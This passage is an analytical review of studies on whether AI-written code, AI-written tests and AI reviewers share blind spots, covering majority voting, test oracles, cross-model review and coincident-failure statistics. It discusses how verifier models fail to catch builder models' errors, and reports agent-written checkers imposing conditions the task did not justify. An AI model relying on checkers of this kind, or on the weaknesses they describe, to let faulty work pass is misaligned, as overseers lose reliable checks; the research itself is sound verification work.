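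The difference between 65% and 55% is weak evidence that common origins matter. Perfectly matching programs form groups, and 21 failing programs can produce 121 perfect pairs only if 16 of them form one group and 2 form another. So 120 of the 121 pairs come from the same 16 programs, and the percentages are based on far fewer than 210 separate observations. Some pairs from the same product are also one model's versions of the same program in two languages, which mixes the effect of the model with that of the product.

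The main fault was using the wrong circle in two of the 15 conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method finds the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many programs computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three and can be much larger. For example, a circle of radius 5 centred on (5,0) contains the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), while their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they don't.

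A smaller fault came from the specification, which allows two ways of measuring an angle. They are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they give different answers in borderline cases under the limited-precision comparison that the specification requires. Ron and colleagues seem to overstate the specification's role when they attribute most of the errors to its weaknesses. The circle conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle, are hard to implement but not ambiguous.

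### Why voting helped less than the average suggests

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took each group's majority answer. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for groups, and 11,844 groups (68%) never failed. But the worst groups failed on 419 inputs.

The published counts make it possible to work out why. Eighteen of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs: the group of 16, which failed on nothing else, and the two worst programs, which also failed elsewhere. Any group of three that contains at least two of these 18 is outvoted by the faulty programs on all 419 inputs. The number of such groups is

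$$\binom{18}{2} \times 30 + \binom{18}{3} = 4{,}590 + 816 = 5{,}406$$

Two other programs shared 10 failures, which caused another 46 groups to fail. That leaves 11,844 failure-free groups, exactly the number Ron and colleagues report, and the mean also comes out at 130.99. Voting therefore removed failures that only one member had, but not those from the common fault, which affected nearly a third of the groups.

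Most of the improvement in the mean came from outvoting the worst program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without that program, voting would reduce the mean only from 173 to 123.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected under independence | about 127 | 115 |
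| z | 100.51 | 29.20 |
| Most programs failing on one input | 8 | 18 |
| Mean failures per million, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Mean failures per million, three programs voting | 37 | 131 |
| Mean joint failures per million, two programs | 13 | 57 |
| The same, expected under independence | 0.36 | 0.10 |

On average, the agents' programs were less independent than the students', despite their lower z. The z doesn't reflect this because K counts an input once whether two programs fail on it or eighteen, and because the worst program's many failures inflate the expected number. Compared in pairs, the agents' programs had fewer failures each than the students' but four times as many in common, and their coincident-failure ratio is about 550, compared with 36 for the students' programs. Rare failures allow larger ratios, so I wouldn't read much into the exact size of that gap.

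The experiment also used only one specification and found essentially one fault. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, so the acceptance tests were unlikely to catch the fault. Each configuration produced only one program, and the circle error might have appeared in a different set of programs on another run. The specification has been public since the 1980s, so the models may have been trained on it or on solutions to it. Ron and colleagues didn't test whether that contributed to the shared fault.

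### Twelve models on 224 problems

A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), avoids depending on one specification by using 224 programming-contest problems. It covered twelve models, five languages (Python, C++, Java, C and Rust) and three styles of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs for every combination. The models included Claude 4.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-v3.2 and GPT-OSS, but not the largest systems available. Nogueira and colleagues left out problems too easy or too hard to produce informative failures, and discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed three basic tests.

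For each pair of programs, they asked whether the two shared more failed tests than their separate failure counts would predict. If program i fails F_i of T tests and program j fails F_j, and the failures fall on tests at random, the expected overlap is E = F_iF_j/T. With O tests failed by both, the score is

$$z_{ij} = \frac{O - E}{\sqrt{\dfrac{F_i F_j (T-F_i)(T-F_j)}{T^2 (T-1)}}}$$

If two programs each fail 3 of 10 tests, the expected overlap is 0.9 tests and the standard deviation is 0.7. The score is then 3.0 if they fail the same three tests and about 1.6 if they share two failures. Two weak programs don't get a high score just because both fail often. But the formula assumes that every test is equally hard, so a test that most programs fail raises the score regardless of the programs' origins.

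The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests, and about 66% of pairs overlapped significantly more than expected by chance. Pairs from the same model scored 0.36 higher than pairs from different models. Prompt style changed the score by only 0.03, so asking a model for an unconventional solution barely changed which tests it failed. The lowest average score for any two models was 0.80, for GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Stronger models tended to overlap less with other models here, but findings from other studies conflict on whether stronger models make more similar errors.

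On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size, the average rose to 3.39. Nogueira and colleagues interpret this as stronger correlation, but the score equals φ multiplied by √(T−1), where T is the number of tests, so some of the increase comes from using more tests. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about twenty edge cases, and two programs with identical failures score 3.0 on ten tests and about 4.4 on twenty. The increase in the gap between same-model and different-model pairs, from 0.36 to 0.78, is more convincing because it is larger than the extra tests alone would produce.

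### How much of the possible gain voting delivers

To measure what this overlap costs, Nogueira and colleagues compared the gain from voting with the gain that independent failures would have given. They call the result redundancy effectiveness:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{R_{\text{vote}} - R_{\text{single}}}{R_{\text{independent}} - R_{\text{single}}}$$

Each R is a reliability, the share of problems on which every test passes. R_single is the average reliability of the group's members, R_vote is the group's reliability under majority vote, and R_independent is what R_vote would be if the members' failures were independent. For example, if R_single is 60%, R_independent is 80% and R_vote is 68%, the effectiveness is 0.4. Single programs in the study had an average reliability of 0.88.

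| Group | Reliability, three programs | Effectiveness | Reliability, five programs | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| One model | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Two or more models | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| One language | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Two or more languages | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| One prompt style | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
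| Two or more prompt styles | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

Groups from one model have the highest reliability and the lowest effectiveness. This is mostly because the basic tests removed more programs from weak models than from strong ones. Say a strong model has 60 surviving programs for a problem and a weak one has 20. There are 34,220 ways to choose three programs from the 60 but only 1,140 from the 20, so if every group counts equally, the strong model supplies 97% of the single-model groups but only 59% of the members of mixed groups. The single-model groups therefore start with better programs, and voting adds little because their members tend to fail on the same tests. In groups of three, all twelve models gained more from voting with other models than with further copies of themselves.

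These results also favour one good version in answer to Hatton's question. The most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that different failures often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault, relying on the overall dimensions of a grid and ignoring how its values were arranged. Test results can therefore make programs look more diverse than they are. Some faults also came mostly from particular models. For example, on one problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that were too slow for large inputs.

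### From two builders to a builder and a verifier

All of these experiments compare builders with other builders, so they are directly relevant to a tester who writes a second program and compares its outputs with those of the first. Knight and Leveson describe a common argument for writing two programs, which is that an output counts as correct if both programs produce it. Among the 48 agent-written programs, 153 of the 1,128 possible pairs (14%) contain two of the 18 that fail on the same 419 inputs. If both programs in such a pair also give the same wrong outputs, which is likely when they share the circle error, comparing them reveals none of these failures. A tester who calculates expected results with the circumcircle formula would miss them too.

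The connection is weaker for a defender who reads the code or a tester who deliberately tries difficult triangles, because the experiments give information about the builder's difficulty function, b(x), but very little about the verifier's, t(x).

Joint failures between builders also don't show that common training caused them, since the students' programs in 1986 failed together too. An unclear specification can lead builders of any origin to make the same mistakes. Bishop's review gives good reason to take this explanation seriously, and Ron and colleagues' design can't rule it out for every fault they found.

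Contest problems are less open to that objection because their requirements are precise and each has one correct behaviour. So I think the best evidence here for an effect of origin is Nogueira and colleagues' comparison of same-model and mixed groups. With three programs, effectiveness was 0.27 for same-model groups and 0.44 for mixed ones. This shows that a model tends to repeat its own errors, but not that different models from one family share errors. One of the most correlated pairs in the study, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2, came from different companies. Even mixed groups got less than half of the gain that independence would have given. The data don't separate the part of that shortfall caused by common training data from the part caused by tests that are hard for every model.

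## Experiments with models that test generated code

A tester usually writes short checks rather than a second program. Each check runs the builder's program on one input and compares the output with an expected answer. Someone has to supply that answer without relying on the program under test. This is the oracle problem, which Ghanem describes as the central unsolved problem of software testing.

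### How a wrong program passes its tests

Suppose a rental company's specification reads "charge for every day from the first to the last". A rental from 1 March to 3 March should then be charged as three days. The builder writes a function that subtracts the first date from the last and returns 2. If the tester also subtracts to work out the expected answer, the test passes. It misses the error even though it runs every line of the function on an input for which the function gives the wrong answer.

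Researchers therefore measure both whether a test triggers a fault and whether it detects the fault. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program and a correct one give different outputs on the test's input. It detects the fault if it also fails on the faulty program and passes on the correct one. In the rental example, only a test that expects 3 detects the fault. A test that expects 2 triggers the fault without detecting it, and so does a test that expects 4, because it fails on both programs.

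The tester can reach the wrong answer through shared context or shared weights. With shared context, it reads the builder's code, or the conversation in which the builder wrote it, and assumes the company wanted the subtraction. With shared weights, it never sees the code but misreads the specification in the same way because it has the same learned assumptions. In the probability models, shared context links the two failures within a single case, as the style guide did, while shared weights make the same cases hard for both builder and tester.

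A model that tests code can repeat the builder's error by copying the answer from the code or by misreading the specification in the same way. Hiding the code prevents the copying but not the shared misreading. A model from another company might read the specification correctly, but it could still copy the answer from code it can see. An experiment can separate the two causes by changing one and holding the other fixed. The same approach works for errors in the task description. *Verification Trap* (2026) uses a design in which the tester receives either the builder's description, which contains a false statement, or a version without that statement.

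### Tests written after faulty code

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured the effect of shared context. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write ten Python programs for each task in three benchmarks. They kept only programs that ran but gave wrong answers and failed no more than half of the benchmark's own tests. For each task, they then chose the remaining program whose fault was hardest to expose.

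The models wrote tests for these faulty programs under several conditions. In one, a new session contained only the task description. In another, the session contained the original request for code, then the faulty program presented as the model's own reply, then a request for tests.

Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests written after the code in the same session. The detection rate was lower after the code for all five models, by 8 to 18 percentage points. Overall, the share of faults missed rose from 75% to 86%, so about 110 more of every 1,000 such faults would escape.

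The harm seems to come from seeing the code, whether or not the model appears to have written it. When the researchers put the description and the faulty code into a new session, detection averaged 13.2 points lower than with the description alone. This was about the same loss as in the continuing conversation, so starting a new session doesn't help if the tester still reads the code. Removing the description and leaving only the code lowered detection by another 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant, so the models apparently made little use of the description once they could see a program.

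Better prompts didn't help much. Asking the models to summarise the code first, reason step by step or check their own tests left detection about 13 to 16 points below the description-only result. On one benchmark, even deliberately vague descriptions beat the original description plus the code by more than 10 points.

Konstantinou and colleagues looked for other explanations:

- Number of tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when asked to check its own work and 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set detected more faults.
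- Coverage. The tests ran between 95% and just over 99% of the programs' lines on average, both with the description alone and in the continuing conversation. As *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) points out, coverage records which lines ran and not whether a test verified anything about their behaviour.
- Choice of inputs. Tests written from the description often triggered the fewest faults, even though they detected the most.

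This leaves wrong expected answers as the likely cause, although the researchers did not examine the answers directly.

The study treats code and tests as the work of the same model throughout, so it isolates shared context and can't show whether shared weights matter. The researchers kept one faulty program per task, so it is unclear whether each model always tested a program it had written. The 75% of faults that even the description-only tests missed could include misreadings shared by builder and tester, but they could equally be faults that any tester would find hard to catch. Because every program was faulty, the experiment doesn't show how often the tests would have rejected a correct one.

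### Bugs that people wrote

Shared context can mislead a tester that has no common origin with the builder. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) used 318 faulty methods from open-source Java projects, each with a corrected version. The bugs came from a long-standing collection of human mistakes, so the models writing the tests had not produced them. One method was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they had the same letters, even if Java stored them as different types of object. The faulty version returned "false" in that case, and a model that saw the faulty code wrote a test expecting "false".

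The researchers call a test misguided if it passes on the faulty version and fails on the corrected one. They compared the tests that 11 models wrote after seeing each version. The count of 11 includes two models twice, once with extended reasoning and once without.

| What the model saw | Misguided tests | Tests that detect the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Corrected code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
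| Faulty code, after a request to look for bugs first | 3.85% | 3.06% |
| A description that the model wrote from the faulty code | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| A description written after looking for bugs | 1.91% | 4.98% |

Most tests fall into neither column, usually because they use inputs on which both versions behave the same. The corrected code wouldn't be available in practice, so its row only shows how much the bug reduces detection.

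Models that detected more bugs when shown corrected code also tended to write more misguided tests when shown faulty code (the correlation between the two rates was 0.72). Greater ability therefore didn't protect them from being misled by faulty code in their context. This may be because a model that follows code accurately also works out correctly what the faulty code does.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the probability that three open models assigned to the finished tests. Each model scored only tests written by models from other developers, to prevent bias towards a model's own style. With DeepSeek-V3 as the scorer, the average log-probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in a misguided test was −1.21 alongside the faulty code and −1.31 alongside the corrected code. Tokens were therefore about 10% more probable, on average, alongside the faulty code. The other two scorers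 showed the same tendency.

The last two rows of the table show a partial remedy, in which the model first writes a description of what the method should do and then writes tests from that description without seeing the code. With the better version of this procedure, the models detected bugs in 87 methods on average, compared with 45 when they worked from the code. Removing the code was necessary, because asking models to look for bugs first made almost no difference when they could still see it. However, two people read the descriptions and found that 15% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21% of those by Qwen3-Coder-Plus still contained the original bug.

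Models can still miss most faults when they write tests without seeing the code. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,066 faults in model-written Python programs, all chosen because fewer than a quarter of the available tests could trigger them. Model-written test suites with high coverage triggered about a third of these faults but detected only 1% to 2%. The researchers then kept the inputs that triggered faults and had models write new expected answers from the task description, with the code hidden. In suites selected by mutation testing, which measures how many small artificial changes to a program the tests detect, average fault detection rose from about 2% to 8%. The best result for any model on any benchmark was 28.6%.

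Even that result overstates the tester's ability, because the tester started with inputs that the researchers already knew would expose the fault. Hamidi and colleagues also report no improvement in suites selected by line or branch coverage, and they say this is because only the expected answers had changed. That explanation is hard to accept, since detection depends on the expected answers, so the average improvement may not be reliable. It still seems clear that most of these faults survived even without shared context. The experiment cannot show how many survived because the builder and tester made the same assumptions and how many because the right answers were hard to work out.

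### Why more tests stop helping

If a model's mistakes resemble one another, its tests may all check similar cases. Ma and colleagues studied 1,840 programming-contest problems, averaging about 37 wrong human submissions each. When they plotted patterns of error, the models' errors clustered tightly, while the human errors were widely scattered. A test that catches one error in a cluster will probably catch many others, but a suite that doesn't test for that kind of error will miss nearly the whole cluster.

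They also derived a formula for how correlation limits a growing test suite. Let p be the average chance that one test detects a fault, and let r be the average correlation between the results of two tests. If n tests are independent, the number of detections has variance np(1−p). Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n−1)r. Dividing n by the same factor gives an effective number of tests, and the formula then treats these as independent:

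$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}, \qquad D \approx 1-(1-p)^{n_{\text{eff}}}$$

Here D is the chance that at least one test detects the fault. As n grows, the effective number of tests approaches 1/r, so D approaches 1 − (1−p)^(1/r) instead of 100%. For example, with p = 0.1 and r = 0.1:

| Number of tests | Detection if independent | Detection according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 43% |
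| 100 | over 99.9% | 62% |
| No limit | 100% | 65% |

By this calculation, any number of correlated tests would detect no more errors than ten independent tests would. In the researchers' data, the detection rate leveled off as they added random inputs and was 83% after 100 tests on problems from one contest site.

The formula is only a rough guide, however, and detection can exceed the limit it gives. Suppose each test has a 19% chance of detecting each fault in one half of a collection and a 1% chance for each fault in the other half. Then p is 0.1, r is 0.09, and the formula puts the limit at 69%. But 100 tests would detect about 82% of these faults, and enough further tests would eventually find them all. Detection would stay permanently below 100% only if there were faults that the tester would never write a suitable test for.

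*VerifierBench* (2026) asked AI agents to write programs that check other agents' solutions, and examined 16 checkers that imposed a condition the task didn't justify. In eight of these cases, the agent had tested its checker only with solutions that already met the condition. For example, a checker for a change to the Django web framework restricted where a solution could make its edits. Every valid solution in the agent's own tests made its edits in the permitted places, so more tests of the same kind would not have revealed the mistake.

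Tests from a second model can fill some of the gaps in the first model's tests. Ma and colleagues scored test suites by how often they caught every known wrong solution to a problem, averaged over suite sizes up to 50 tests. On problems from the contest site Codeforces, inputs from DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.201, inputs from Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.169, and a mixture of the two scored 0.263. This shows that different models choose usefully different inputs. Because a correct program supplied the expected answers, the experiment didn't test whether a second model would avoid the first one's misreading of a specification.

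### Do model-written tests miss model-written errors?

Ma and colleagues found that model-made suites missed human bugs far more often than model bugs. This counts against one kind of correlated error, in which models choose test inputs that avoid their own mistakes. It leaves open whether models repeat their misreadings in the expected answers, because in LiveCodeBench, the benchmark they examined, models supply the inputs and a correct program supplies the answers. If a builder and a tester both misread the rental rule, the mistake would still be caught, because the correct program would return 3. The suites also missed many model errors. When the researchers submitted model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench to another site's tests, 20% of those for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones turned out to be wrong.

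Human bugs may be harder for models to expose. Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, gave 19 models a problem and a wrong human solution and asked for one input that would make the solution fail. The best model, Qwen3-32B, succeeded 43.8% of the time, while two human experts averaged 93.3% on a sample of problems. Seeing the faulty program seems to have helped people much more than models. Working from the problem alone, the experts exposed 56.2% of wrong solutions with a single input, and Qwen3-32B exposed 50.8%. The two tasks used different samples of programs, so the comparison is approximate.

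The results differ when the model also has to supply the expected answers. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four recent models write test suites from a specification alone, then ran the suites on a correct human program and on wrong programs for the same request. The tests on wrong programs cover only projects where the model that wrote the tests had also produced a wrong program.

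| Model | Suites that pass the correct human program | Wrong programs that the suites fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% |

A perfect suite would score 100% in both columns. A suite that passed or failed programs at random would have two scores that add up to about 100%. Fable 5's add up to 69% and GPT-5.6's to 81%, so their suites passed wrong programs at a higher rate than the correct one. Shared assumptions could explain this. If a model misunderstands a request, its suite would accept programs with the same misunderstanding and reject a correct program. However, GLM-5.2's suites did better than chance, and the evidence is limited. Fable 5's score for wrong programs comes from seven projects and GPT-5.6's from ten, with a 95% interval of 23% to 78% for GPT-5.6. The two columns also cover different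 sets of projects, and there is no comparison with another model's suites on the same wrong programs.

Tools that look for agreement between programs and tests could turn a shared misreading into apparent confirmation. Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, present one such tool, ConVerTest, as a remedy for the large share of model-written tests that are invalid. It generates several programs and several tests from the task description, then groups together the programs that pass the same tests. Each group's score is

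$$\text{score} = (\text{number of tests passed}) \times \sqrt{\text{number of programs in the group}}$$

The tool takes a program from the highest-scoring group as correct and discards the tests that this program fails. On average, this raises the share of valid tests by up to 39% over the alternatives. But the method treats the programs and tests as independent evidence. Suppose nine of ten programs contain the subtraction error in the rental example, and eight of ten tests expect its result. The wrong group scores 8 × √9 = 24 and the one correct program scores 2 × √1 = 2. The tool would choose a wrong program and discard the only two correct tests.

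### Crossing code authors with test authors

Pairing every builder with every tester can show whether shared weights matter, provided that the test writer can't see the code. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) does this for one narrow task, repairing programs after a software library has changed its interface. The models wrote their tests from a prompt designed for a "blind" writer. Each model family's tests then gated the repairs from every family, so a wrong repair that passed the tests was released.

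When the same model wrote the repair and the tests, the gate released 16.1% of wrong repairs on average, compared with 18.7% when different models wrote them. Models therefore missed their own errors at about 0.86 times the rate for other models' errors. This ratio would have been above 1 if models were especially likely to miss their own errors. The evidence is good because every model's tests were paired with every model's repairs, and general differences in ability largely cancel out. The paper concludes that the test writer's ability seems to matter more than its independence from the repair writer.

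The same study found that when a model misinterprets a release note, its tests often contain the same misinterpretation. In a subset of 23 tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B made 76 wrong repairs. Its own tests let 10 of them through, while tests from the study's designated blind writer let 2 through. Both writers used the same prompt, so the difference comes from the test writer. Much of it could be due to the writers' ability, since smaller models wrote fewer valid tests.

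These results are compatible if shared misreadings do occur but cause only a small part of the errors that tests miss. The average over all repairs could then hide an effect that matters for flaws of meaning. Library repairs may also be easier to test than the invoice route, because release notes state how a library's new interface should behave and the invoice route has no such notes.

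## Experiments with models that review generated code

A tester has to work out the right answer for a particular input, while a reviewer reads the program and judges whether it is correct, often without running it. If the builder forgot the ownership check on the invoice route, a reviewer from the same model family might overlook the omission for the same reason, so some teams use a model from another company as the reviewer. That model may catch more errors because it misses different ones than the builder does, or just because it is better at reviewing. If the gain comes from skill, one reviewer is best for every builder, but if it comes from the difference between models, the best reviewer depends on which model wrote the code.

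### Two models in all four pairings

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 draft Python solutions to 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's. The reviewer saw only the problem and the draft, could not run code, and had to return a final program, which could be the draft unchanged. Hidden tests determined which drafts and final programs were correct.

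| Writer | Reviewer | Drafts that passed | Final programs that passed | Failing drafts fixed | Passing drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 83 (71.6%) | 104 (89.7%) | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) |
| Codex | Codex | 83 (71.6%) | 98 (84.5%) | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7%) |
| Claude | Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 106 (91.4%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (3%) |
| Claude | Codex | 106 (91.4%) | 96 (82.8%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) |

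Both reviewers improved Codex's drafts significantly. Claude's self-review changed nothing overall, and Codex made Claude's work significantly worse.

Claude fixed five more of Codex's failures than Codex did, as we would expect if Codex had blind spots that Claude lacked. But Codex still fixed nearly two thirds of its own failures, and the gap is small. A paired test counts only the drafts that one reviewer fixed and the other didn't. Even if Claude fixed everything that Codex fixed and five more, two equally good reviewers would produce a split that uneven 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25% of the time.

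Claude and Codex each fixed 3 of Claude's failures. If Claude were especially likely to miss its own errors, it should lose the lead over Codex that it had on Codex's drafts. With the same lead, Claude would have fixed 3.7 of its own failures, so the evidence that it misses its own errors is a shortfall of less than one draft.

A difference in skill explains these results at least as well. Claude wrote better solutions, so it could correct more of Codex's. The ten problems that Claude failed were probably among the hardest in the set, so we would expect both reviewers to fix few of them. Claude also took 86 seconds per problem, compared with 39 for Codex. Xiang and colleagues suggest that this is because Claude checks its work more as it writes, which would leave fewer errors for any reviewer to find. They acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of which model reviews which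 from the effect of the difference in ability.

A reviewer that ignored the draft and solved the problem again would also count as having fixed the draft. The experiment didn't include a second independent attempt by each writer, so it's unclear how many of Codex's 21 fixes to its own drafts required any reviewing. At least one of Claude's fixes involved no reasoning about the program, because it only removed formatting marks that had stopped the evaluator from reading the code.

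### When corrections do more harm than good

Let q be the share of drafts that fail, f the share of failing drafts that the reviewer fixes, and g the share of passing drafts that it breaks. Review changes the pass rate by

$$\Delta = q f - (1-q)\,g$$

When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed 3 of the 10 that failed and broke 13 of the 106 that passed. The change in the pass rate was 0.086 × 0.30 − 0.914 × 0.123, a loss of 8.6 percentage points. With 13 programs broken, the result would have been worse than no review even if Codex had fixed all ten failures. With three fixes, it could have broken at most three passing drafts without lowering the pass rate.

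A reviewer must make fewer false corrections when the builder is better, because fewer drafts need fixing and more can be broken. Codex broke 7% of passing drafts when it reviewed its own work. Its fixes could outweigh that damage because 28% of its drafts were failing. The same rate on Claude's drafts would have broken about eight programs, still more than the three it fixed.

In one case, Codex replaced Claude's working method of finding medians with a different data structure that failed the tests. From a handful of such cases, Xiang and colleagues got the impression that Codex tended to start again when it was unsure, while Claude repaired one detail and kept the rest. They didn't measure how often this happened. The prompt always required the reviewer to submit a program, which may also have encouraged rewriting. In a workflow where the reviewer only comments, a false alarm takes someone's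 time but doesn't replace working code unless the builder acts on it.

### Two reviews by one model or by two

An organisation can also use a reviewer from the same model family together with one from outside it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, for a total of 150. Claude itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash, reviewed the work in 900 sessions.

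| Two reviews, each in a new session | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, on the same 145 | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review, found significantly more errors than two Claude reviews (p = 0.006). It also found 4.1 percentage points more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, but this difference wasn't significant (95% interval −2.1 to 10.3). Two GPT-5.4 reviews therefore achieved most of the mixed pair's improvement over two Claude reviews. GPT-5.4 could have done better because it was more skilled at finding these errors, or because it didn't share blind spots with the model that wrote the work. Only one model wrote the work, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

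The reviewers found partly different errors. In the main comparison, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, of which 35 were the same. Song measures overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of errors both reviewers found divided by the number at least one found, which here is 35/85, or 41%. Averaged over all runs, the overlap was 52% between two Claude reviews, 59% between two GPT-5.4 reviews and 46% between a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review. However, overlap also falls when one reviewer finds far fewer errors than the other, so these averages are an imperfect measure of how much the reviewers' blind spots differ.

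The two companies' models also did not fail independently. If they had, about 54 of the 150 errors would have been missed by both, but the actual number was 65. Adding a third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

The combined result also mixes code with documents. Song scores individual reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the reviewer reports. On documents, every outside reviewer scored higher than Claude. On code, Claude scored highest, at 40.7%, when it saw only the code. GPT-5.4 scored 29.8% under the same condition and 37.2% when it also saw the original request. Claude scored higher on code because it raised fewer false alarms. Song speculates that the model that wrote the code understands its patterns better than an outsider does. Some of the outsiders' false alarms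 fit this idea. A keyword search attributed 187 of their 1,995 false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and in most of these the reviewer reported that a real feature or tool didn't exist.

Song discloses several problems with the records:

- The 360 sessions in which Claude reviewed its own work have no raw output, only files into which another session transcribed the findings. In several runs, all 30 files have the same timestamp.
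- In one run, 92% of the descriptions of errors appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song excluded that run and calls the remaining Claude records unverified.
- An automatic matcher decided whether a finding corresponded to a planted error, and a matching line number was enough, even if the reviewer described a different problem.
- The matcher compared words with a Korean answer key, while 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main run were in English. It may have given Claude too little credit.
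- GPT-5.4 ran inside an agent that could read files, and Song has no record of which folder it was in. None of its findings mention the answer key.

The missing raw output affects the main comparison because both sides include a Claude review. I'd treat the 14-point gain as a reason to run a better experiment, not as an estimate of how much a second model helps.

### What planted errors leave out

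If someone deletes the ownership check from the invoice route of a finished application, a reviewer can notice that the routes for receipts and refunds still have it. If the builder instead mistakenly treats all invoices as visible to all customers, it will leave the check out wherever invoices appear, and will describe and test the application accordingly. The reviewer then has fewer clues that the same check is missing.

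A reviewer's miss rate on planted errors predicts its miss rate on the builder's own errors well only if both kinds occur in similar cases and are equally hard to spot. In Song's experiment, every piece of work contained one planted error of each of five types, while a real builder's errors would cluster where it is weak. According to Song's logs, Claude also planted the errors, so they reflect what Claude considers an error. It's hard to predict whether this made them easier or harder for Claude to find.

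Claude presumably also made some mistakes of its own in the 30 pieces of work. These are the errors that matter for studying shared blind spots, but the scoring counted finding one as a false alarm.

Planted-error experiments are also often small. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, used eight cases with a planted defect and reviewed each three times with a pipeline of models from different companies. A one-pass version found the defect in 14 of the 24 reviews, and a two-pass version found it in 22. The difference is significant (p = 0.017) if the 24 reviews are independent, but three reviews of the same defect tend to have the same result. When Kwon treated the eight cases as the units, p rose to 0.0625. In two versions that used identical prompts for the first pass, that pass found the defect in 15 and 20 reviews, a larger gap than the two or three that either second pass added.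 Song's three rounds of Claude reviews found 56, 37 and 29 of the same 150 errors. In a single comparison of two reviewers, this kind of variation can easily be mistaken for an effect of model family.

### Models checking one another's natural mistakes

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, avoided planted errors by having 37 open models check answers that they and other models had given. The questions covered mathematics, logic puzzles and factual knowledge, but not code. They measured a checker's value by its gain:

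$$\text{gain} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) - P(\text{correct})$$

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and 75% of the answers that the checker accepts are correct, the gain from checking is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other families. Models that were better at answering questions were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

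This is the broadest evidence for using a different model as the checker, but the models' skill affects it in two ways. Checking can raise the accuracy of a model that is right 90% of the time by at most 10 percentage points, so a strong model can improve its own results less than those of weaker models. A strong model's wrong answers also tend to be on hard questions, as with the ten problems that Claude failed, so any checker would be more likely to accept them.

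These problems affect the finding on similarity less. Lu and colleagues measured how closely the text of solutions from pairs of different models matched. The closer the match, the more often the checker accepted wrong answers, even when the models came from different families. Comparing vendor names would not reveal this kind of similarity. However, capable models may write similar solutions because both are usually right, so ability could also explain part of this result.

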